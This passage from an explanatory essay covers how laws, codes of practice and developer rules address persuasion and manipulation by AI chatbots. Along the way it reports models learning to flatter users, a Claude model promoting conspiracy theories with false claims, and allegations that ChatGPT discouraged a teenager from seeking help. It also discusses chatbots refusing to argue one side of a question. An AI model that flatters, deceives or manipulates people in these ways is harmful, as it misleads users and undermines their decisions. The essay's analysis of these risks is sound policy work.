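Article 50 and the state laws on bots and companions require operators to disclose that a chatbot is an AI, but not what it is trying to persuade people of, or how. In experiments, disclosing a chatbot's aim or methods has affected persuasion more than disclosing that it is an AI. A campaign's chatbot could comply with these laws by announcing that it is an AI, then argue for a candidate while appearing impartial.

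Even the rules on identity may not cover some messages. California's bot law covers accounts on public websites and apps, so it may not apply to the AI text messages that campaigns sent to voters in 2026. Under Article 50, AI-generated text on matters of public interest needs no label if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Anyone who repeated the Reddit experiment in the EU might try to use that exemption, since the Zurich researchers had reviewed the AI's comments. The separate duty to tell people that they are interacting with an AI would be harder to avoid.

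A disclosure rule is also hard to enforce when nobody can detect a breach. The moderators of Change My View learned about the experiment because the researchers told them, but people running a covert influence operation would not do that. Machine-readable marks may help, but people can remove them by rewriting the text or use an open model that doesn't add them.

Disclosure rules work worst for influence that nobody intended. If a model has learned from users' ratings to flatter them, the company has no sponsor to name and no instruction to publish. It could disclose how often the model flatters people, but it would have to measure this first.

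### Disclosure that people are owed

A surgeon has to tell patients about the risks of an operation, even if nearly all of them go ahead with it, because the decision is theirs and they can't properly make it without knowing what they are agreeing to. A similar argument applies to AI persuasion. Someone who replies to a stranger's account of being raped may offer sympathy or describe something that happened to them. They are entitled to know whether the stranger is a real person, whatever effect the conversation has on their opinions.

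Some people also act differently once they know which products are sponsored. In the e-book experiment, participants could keep the book they had chosen or take a dollar instead. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and let them decide again, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups a chatbot had tried to persuade. Most people's choices stayed the same, but that is no reason to withhold the information from the others. The drop was just as large among people who had already seen the labels, which suggests the labels hadn't told them everything they wanted to know.

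Disclosure can also help people who are not part of the conversation. If a campaign has to publish its chatbot's instructions, journalists and opponents can check whether it tells different voters different things, even if no voter reads the instructions.

The main objection is that a company could use a notice that has no effect as an excuse, pointing to its "Sponsored" label and blaming customers for whatever they bought. But giving people information they are owed doesn't fulfil every other duty to them. A surgeon who has explained the risks must still operate competently, and a pension adviser who has disclosed a commission must still not mislead the client about the charges.

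## What other rules and design limits have been proposed?

The European Union bans AI manipulation that causes significant harm, and the leading AI companies have published rules against their models manipulating people. Other proposals would make AI persuasion more accurate, more balanced or slower, or require an assistant to put its user first. Experiments support a few of these ideas, but nobody has tested most of them. Nearly all the proposals would also give a company or a regulator more control over what an AI may argue.

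### The European ban

A company can't avoid the EU's ban on manipulation just by disclosing what it is doing. The ban, Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, has applied since February 2025, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain how to interpret it. It covers supplying or using an AI system only if the system uses a banned technique, distorts a choice, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

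The ban covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. A technique can count as purposefully manipulative even if nobody intended the manipulation. One of the European Commission's examples is a system that learns to manipulate people because doing so improves its ratings in training. The ban doesn't apply if the manipulation is incidental and the company has taken suitable precautions, so companies have a reason to test for sycophancy and reduce it.

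A technique distorts a choice if it appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision and so leads them to decide differently. Authorities can act before this happens, and they usually consider how an average member of the affected group would react. The EU's highest court has held that even accurate information may mislead people if a company presents it in a distorting way.

The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Whether it is significant depends on how severe, lasting and widespread it is, and on how vulnerable the victims are.

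Suppose a bank's chatbot hides that a pension plan charges 1 percentage point a year more than an equally good rival. If €200,000 would grow by 5% a year in the rival plan, a client who chose the more expensive one would have about €438,000 after 20 years instead of €531,000. That loss is probably a significant harm. If the bank had hidden a single fee of €40, the technique would be the same but the ban probably wouldn't apply. The table applies the three tests to this case and four others.

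| Chatbot | Banned technique? | Distorted choice? | Significant harm? | Banned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hides pension charges that cost €93,000 | Yes | Yes | Probably | Probably |
| Hides a €40 fee | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Plays on users' loneliness to keep them talking | Yes | Probably | If they become seriously dependent | Sometimes |
| Invents facts to win votes | Yes | Probably | Hard to show | Probably not |
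| Uses subliminal messages to help smokers quit | Yes | Probably | No | No |

The smoking example comes from the European Commission. It shows that a wrongful method of influence is not enough to get a chatbot banned, even though many philosophers would call this one manipulative.

The gap matters most in politics. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that political profiling could significantly affect citizens without causing them significant harm. A voter who changes sides because of a false claim loses something important, but not money or health. The Forum also finds the overall threshold high and some of its elements very subjective.

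Defenders of the ban can reply that it should be reserved for serious cases because it carries the AI Act's heaviest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Other laws cover some of the remaining cases. For example, EU consumer law prohibits misleading sales practices without requiring significant harm, so it could apply to the €40 fee, though it wouldn't apply to the campaign's chatbot, which isn't selling anything. The guidelines are also non-binding (Pingen, 2025, *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*), so courts could read the ban more broadly or more narrowly.

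The EU's AI Office and national authorities began enforcing AI Act rules on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The AI Office is responsible for chatbots whose provider also built the underlying model, such as ChatGPT. A campaign that built a chatbot on another company's model would usually answer to a national authority.

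### The code for advanced models

A second part of the AI Act covers the most advanced models themselves, rather than the products built on them. Their developers must assess and reduce large-scale risks, and can show they are doing so by following a voluntary code. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that every signatory must consider, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of human control. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, but Meta refused.

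Samwald and colleagues define harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", aimed at the public or at people who make important decisions. This is broader than Article 5 in some ways, because it includes beliefs that never lead to a decision and counts persuasion as a possible method alongside deception. The definition would cover a model that could help a campaign mislead millions of voters, even if no single voter suffered much.

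But the code doesn't ban such a model. Before release, a developer must work out how the model could cause the harm, test the model, and compare the results with limits the developer has set and justified. If the risk is too high, the developer must add safeguards and assess it again. MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis* objected that an earlier draft left developers a lot of room for subjective judgment, citing manipulation as an example. The final definition has the same weakness, because identifying "distortion" requires a judgment about what people would have believed without it.

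The requirement to report to the AI Office partly addresses this objection, because a developer must describe its reasoning and the AI Office can reject it. Fines for developers of these models can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

### When developers would hold a model back

Many AI companies also have frameworks that set out which abilities would make a model too dangerous to release without extra safeguards. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. The three largest American developers treat persuasion differently.

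Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), updated in April, keeps a threshold for harmful manipulation that the company added in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as a likely result. The company compares this harm with what would happen without generative AI. It tests models to get warning before one reaches the threshold. A model that reaches it needs safeguards and a written argument that it is safe, and an internal body must accept that argument before release.

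The company calls this threshold exploratory and has not attached a number to "substantially" or "severe", so it is unclear whether the result against champion debaters comes close. Moving strangers' opinions by 13 points is a substantial change, but 11 of those points disappeared within months.

Google DeepMind may also take into account what competitors have released. If an equally capable public model has weaker safeguards, releasing another adds little risk. This is reasonable for a single release, but if every company did the same, the least careful one would set the standard for all. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, criticizes the framework for still relying on internal judgment with limited accountability to outsiders.

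OpenAI has moved in the opposite direction. Its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four severe risks. A model at the highest risk level could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest, which is close to the stronger meaning of superhuman persuasion. OpenAI rated several models "medium", the level for content about as persuasive as typical human writing.

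In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of tracked risks. Under the new criteria, a tracked risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm has to be either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said it would instead deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, its restrictions on political campaigning and its investigations of influence operations.

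The evidence since then supports both sides of this decision. Models have beaten expert persuaders, so they would now seem to exceed the old "medium" level. But the effects of a single conversation fade, few people respond to campaign chatbots, and no known case of AI persuasion comes near OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The main weakness of the new approach is that no test result would automatically delay a future model's release, even if that model could change minds far more deeply.

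In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic recognised that highly persuasive models could be dangerous but considered the ability too poorly understood to include in its commitments. That was a fair description of the science at the time, but a company can set a provisional threshold despite uncertainty, as Google DeepMind did a year later.

The European code narrows these differences. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it, so they must assess the models they offer in the EU for harmful manipulation, even if their own frameworks don't require it.

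### Rules for how a model behaves

A company uses a framework to decide whether to release a model, and conduct rules to set how the model should treat people after release. OpenAI publishes its conduct rules in its Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes its own in a document it calls Claude's constitution. Both companies use these documents in training.

The 2025 versions of the Model Spec focus on whose aims the model serves. OpenAI tells the model never to steer users towards its own agenda, including by psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts or emphasising only some viewpoints. Users can still ask for persuasive political writing, but the model must not help manipulate particular people or groups by exploiting their characteristics for political purposes. For example, a campaign may ask for a speech in favour of a congestion charge, but not for messages that play on one anxious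 voter's fears.

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, covers methods in more detail. Claude may not exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass someone's reason, and may appeal to emotion only where the appeal is accurate and relevant. The rule on emotion resembles Noggle's view that an emotion should fit the situation. Businesses that build products on Claude can restrict what it does, but they can't have it manipulate users against the users' own interests, for example with false urgency. Arguing one side of a debate at a user's request does not count as dishonesty, because the user knows the argument is one-sided.

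Anthropic adds a test. If Claude is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. The test works well on the pension adviser, who could comfortably disclose why they recommended a plan but not why they left out its charges. It also catches influence that uses only true statements, which a fact-checker would miss.

The test works less well for influence that the model does not recognise as influence. A model that has learned to flatter users may not have a plan it could disclose. An open guilt trip also passes, because it hides nothing. Training shapes what a model is "comfortable" with, so a badly trained model might be comfortable with almost anything. Outsiders could run the test without relying on the model's comfort by showing users a full explanation of how a chatbot influenced them and asking whether they object.

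Written rules also don't guarantee good behaviour. In the conspiracy experiments, Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released after the constitution, promoted the theories when told to and often made false claims, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories. The published rules are still useful, because outsiders can use them to say that Claude failed to do what Anthropic had promised.

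### Accuracy and balance

The simplest design limit is to require a persuader to be accurate. It also has some of the best evidence behind it. Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut its ability to promote conspiracy theories by about two thirds but barely reduced its ability to debunk them.

The rule would do less on ordinary political questions, because both sides can make plenty of true claims. It might also affect the two sides unequally. In the election experiments in the United States, Canada and Poland, AIs that argued for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, so a strict accuracy rule would have blocked more of what they said. Supporters of those candidates might see this as bias. A rule can be fair even if one side breaks it more often, but only if people trust whoever checks the claims, and the automated checkers in these experiments are also AI models.

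A model can use accurate facts selectively, so some developers also ask for balance. Anthropic tells Claude to give balanced information on genuinely contested questions, avoid loaded terms, and generally not volunteer its own opinion on divisive political topics. Testers can measure balance by giving a model paired requests from opposite sides, such as essays for and against stricter immigration rules, and comparing the quality of the replies.

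The economic theory of persuasion by interpretation gives some support to presenting both sides, because rival persuaders protect a listener from any single one. But when persuaders compete, the listener also tends to end up with their original belief and learns nothing from the facts. People learn more from an adviser who weighs the evidence than from one who just gives both sides equal space.

Balance can also mislead when the evidence is one-sided. A chatbot that gave equal space to the claim that fire could not have weakened the World Trade Center's steel would make a settled question look open. Anthropic rightly says that aiming for balance doesn't justify false balance, but the developer then has to decide which questions are settled.

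### Slower conversations and time to think

A limit on length and speed would probably remove the AI's advantage over expert humans, as it did in the contest with the debaters.

Slowing replies would be impractical for a general assistant, since few people would wait a minute and a half for each short reply about a recipe. A limit that applied only to campaign or sales chatbots would be more practical, but it would reduce persuasion, not prevent it. Slowing the AI reduced its effect of about 13 points by 4.2 points, so a campaign could make up the loss by holding about one and a half times as many conversations. A chatbot could do that more easily than a human canvasser, if enough voters were willing to talk. The limit would also make honest debunking less effective, since that seems to rely on supplying facts too.

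Another way to slow people down is a pause between the conversation and the decision. EU consumers already have 14 days to withdraw from most online purchases. A similar rule could let people cancel a donation, an investment or a subscription that a chatbot had talked them into.

Persuasion fades, which suggests that a delay might help. In the largest British study, 36% to 42% of a conversation's effect remained after a month. If influence on purchases faded as quickly as influence on opinions, a month's delay would remove more than half of it. Two weeks might remove much less, and the effect of debunking conspiracy theories lasted far longer than two weeks. A delay would also hold up good decisions, such as booking a vaccination, so it makes most sense for commitments that are expensive and hard to undo.

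Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig (2026), in *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI*, argue for building friction into the conversation. They think chatbots can mislead people because using them is easy and pleasant, and that users take part in their own deception by treating the chatbot as a person. Their main example is *Raine v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit in which the parents of a teenager who killed himself allege that ChatGPT gradually became his main companion, discouraged him from seeking help and gave him information about methods of suicide.

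A single reply may not reveal such a pattern. Narwane and colleagues therefore want regulators to audit conversations over time, using measures that can flag a growing dependency before the harm becomes irreversible. Their position paper doesn't test any of these tools. Auditing months of intimate conversation would create a serious privacy problem, though an automated system on the user's device could do some of the monitoring without sending the conversation to anyone.

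### Testing by outsiders

Because companies have an interest in passing their own tests, the European code also requires independent evaluators to test a model for each of the listed risks, including manipulation. The developer must give them access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards and enough time to test it. Samwald and colleagues suggest at least 20 business days in most cases. The developer may not study the evaluators' test conversations without permission.

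A developer can go ahead without outsiders in two cases. It can do so if it searched early and found nobody qualified, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days. It can also do so if its model is at least as safe as one that has already passed, which it shows partly by comparing the two on relevant benchmarks.

The second exception could be a problem for persuasion. Post-training alone apparently made one version of GPT-4o much more persuasive than another, yet a math or coding benchmark might have shown little difference between them. The exception's safety therefore depends on whether developers count a persuasion test among the relevant benchmarks.

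Long-term effects are harder to evaluate. Google DeepMind's main study of manipulation had more than 10,000 participants but covered only single conversations. No evaluator can find out in 20 business days how using an assistant for a year affects people. The code partly makes up for this by requiring developers to keep monitoring a model after release. A company could also release a new version to a random half of its users first and compare the two groups, as companies already do to test product changes.

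### Loyalty and independent checking

Some scholars want AI assistants to owe their users a duty of loyalty, like the one doctors and lawyers owe their patients and clients. Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues argued for this in *AI Loyalty* (2020). A loyal assistant would put its user's interests before those of the company that built it or the advertisers that pay for it.

A duty of loyalty goes further than disclosure because it addresses the conflict of interest itself, and the difference could be large. In the e-book experiment, the chatbot kept most of its influence despite the warning and labels, whereas a loyal assistant would not have promoted sponsored books.

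Khan and Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, criticised an earlier proposal to place fiduciary duties on companies that hold people's data. They argued that a company funded by advertising can't be loyal to both its users and its shareholders, and that a vague duty might distract lawmakers from limiting the business model. Supporters can reply that doctors at for-profit hospitals still owe a duty to patients, though a doctor can personally refuse an order and lose a licence. For an AI assistant, the duty would have to fall on the company, with penalties large enough to outweigh the advertising revenue.

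Loyalty to one user can also harm others. An assistant that always took its user's side in a quarrel would be sycophantic, and a perfectly loyal one might help its user manipulate someone else. A duty of loyalty would have to serve the interests a user holds on reflection, within limits that protect other people.

A user could have a second AI check the first instead of relying on one assistant to be loyal. The second AI might list the claims in a conversation, look for missing facts and point out where the first is pressuring the user. In experiments, a second chatbot that rebutted false claims and an interface that highlighted manipulative phrases both worked well, but they had information that an ordinary user's checker would lack, such as the first chatbot's instructions or plan.

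Without that help, false alarms could be a serious problem. Suppose 10 conversations in every 1,000 are manipulative, and a checker catches 9 of them but also flags 5% of the 990 honest ones. It would flag about 59 conversations, and only 9 of them would be manipulative. Users would soon ignore its warnings or stop trusting good advice.

The checker is also a persuader, and if the same company built both systems, they might share a slant. Users could choose a checker from a different company. The checker could also do a narrower job, such as listing the charges that a pension chatbot left out, since that list is much easier to verify than a verdict that the chatbot is manipulative.

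### Who decides what a model will argue for?

Each of these safeguards requires someone to judge content. An accuracy rule requires deciding what is true, and a balance rule requires deciding which questions are open. Developers currently make most of these decisions. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that this could let a few companies decide which causes benefit from highly persuasive AI.

Suppose the best model will argue for a congestion charge but not against one, perhaps because its developer regards opposition as misinformation about air quality. Campaigners for the charge could then use it to hold thousands of effective conversations, while their opponents would have to use a weaker model or human canvassers. The developer would have influenced the vote even though it never told voters what to think.

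Refusing is sometimes right, since few people would want a model to argue for a fraudulent cancer cure just because it helps doctors argue against one. A sensible compromise would be for models to refuse when a claim is clearly false or dangerous, and otherwise to argue for either side equally well or for neither. Testers could check whether a model follows this rule by sending it matching requests from opposite sides.

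Publishing the rules also helps, because critics can then object to them. But a public document doesn't show how a model behaves on thousands of particular questions, and a company can change that behaviour in an update. Regular outside tests would make such changes harder to hide.

Competition between developers limits the power of each, and so do open models, which campaigners can download and adapt to argue for any position. But open models also weaken all of these safeguards, because someone who runs their own model can remove its rules, and no company can stop them.

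### The free-speech objection

Persuasion is a main purpose of free speech. A law against AI that persuades people too well would penalize the use of good arguments because they work, and a government could use it against its critics. A person who asks a chatbot for the best case against their own view also has a right to hear it. So even people who worry about AI persuasion may not want a regulator to decide how much of it is acceptable.

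This objection is strongest in the United States, where the Constitution protects political speech and even many lies. In October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive election deepfakes on these grounds. It is less clear whether a chatbot's own output counts as protected speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a case about a teenager's suicide, another federal judge declined to rule that it does.

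Laws that require balance have a mixed history. From 1949 to 1987, American broadcasters had to present contrasting views on controversial issues. The Supreme Court upheld this "fairness doctrine" in 1969, partly because broadcast frequencies were scarce. But in 1974 it struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had attacked. Chatbots don't need broadcast frequencies, which makes them more like newspapers, although having only a few leading assistants is also a kind of scarcity.

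The best way to meet the objection is to regulate conduct rather than opinions. Laws against fraud, impersonation and secret commissions already restrict what people may say, and few people regard them as censorship. Applied to AI, they would stop a chatbot from posing as a rape survivor or hiding a pension's charges, whatever view it was promoting. A limit on the speed of campaign chatbots would apply equally to every party, though a court might ask why voters who want fast answers shouldn't have them.

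The American Constitution restrains governments, not companies, so OpenAI and Anthropic can lawfully have their assistants refuse to argue for a position, and forcing the companies to allow it could violate their own freedom of speech. But if every leading assistant refuses, the effect on users may be much the same as a ban.
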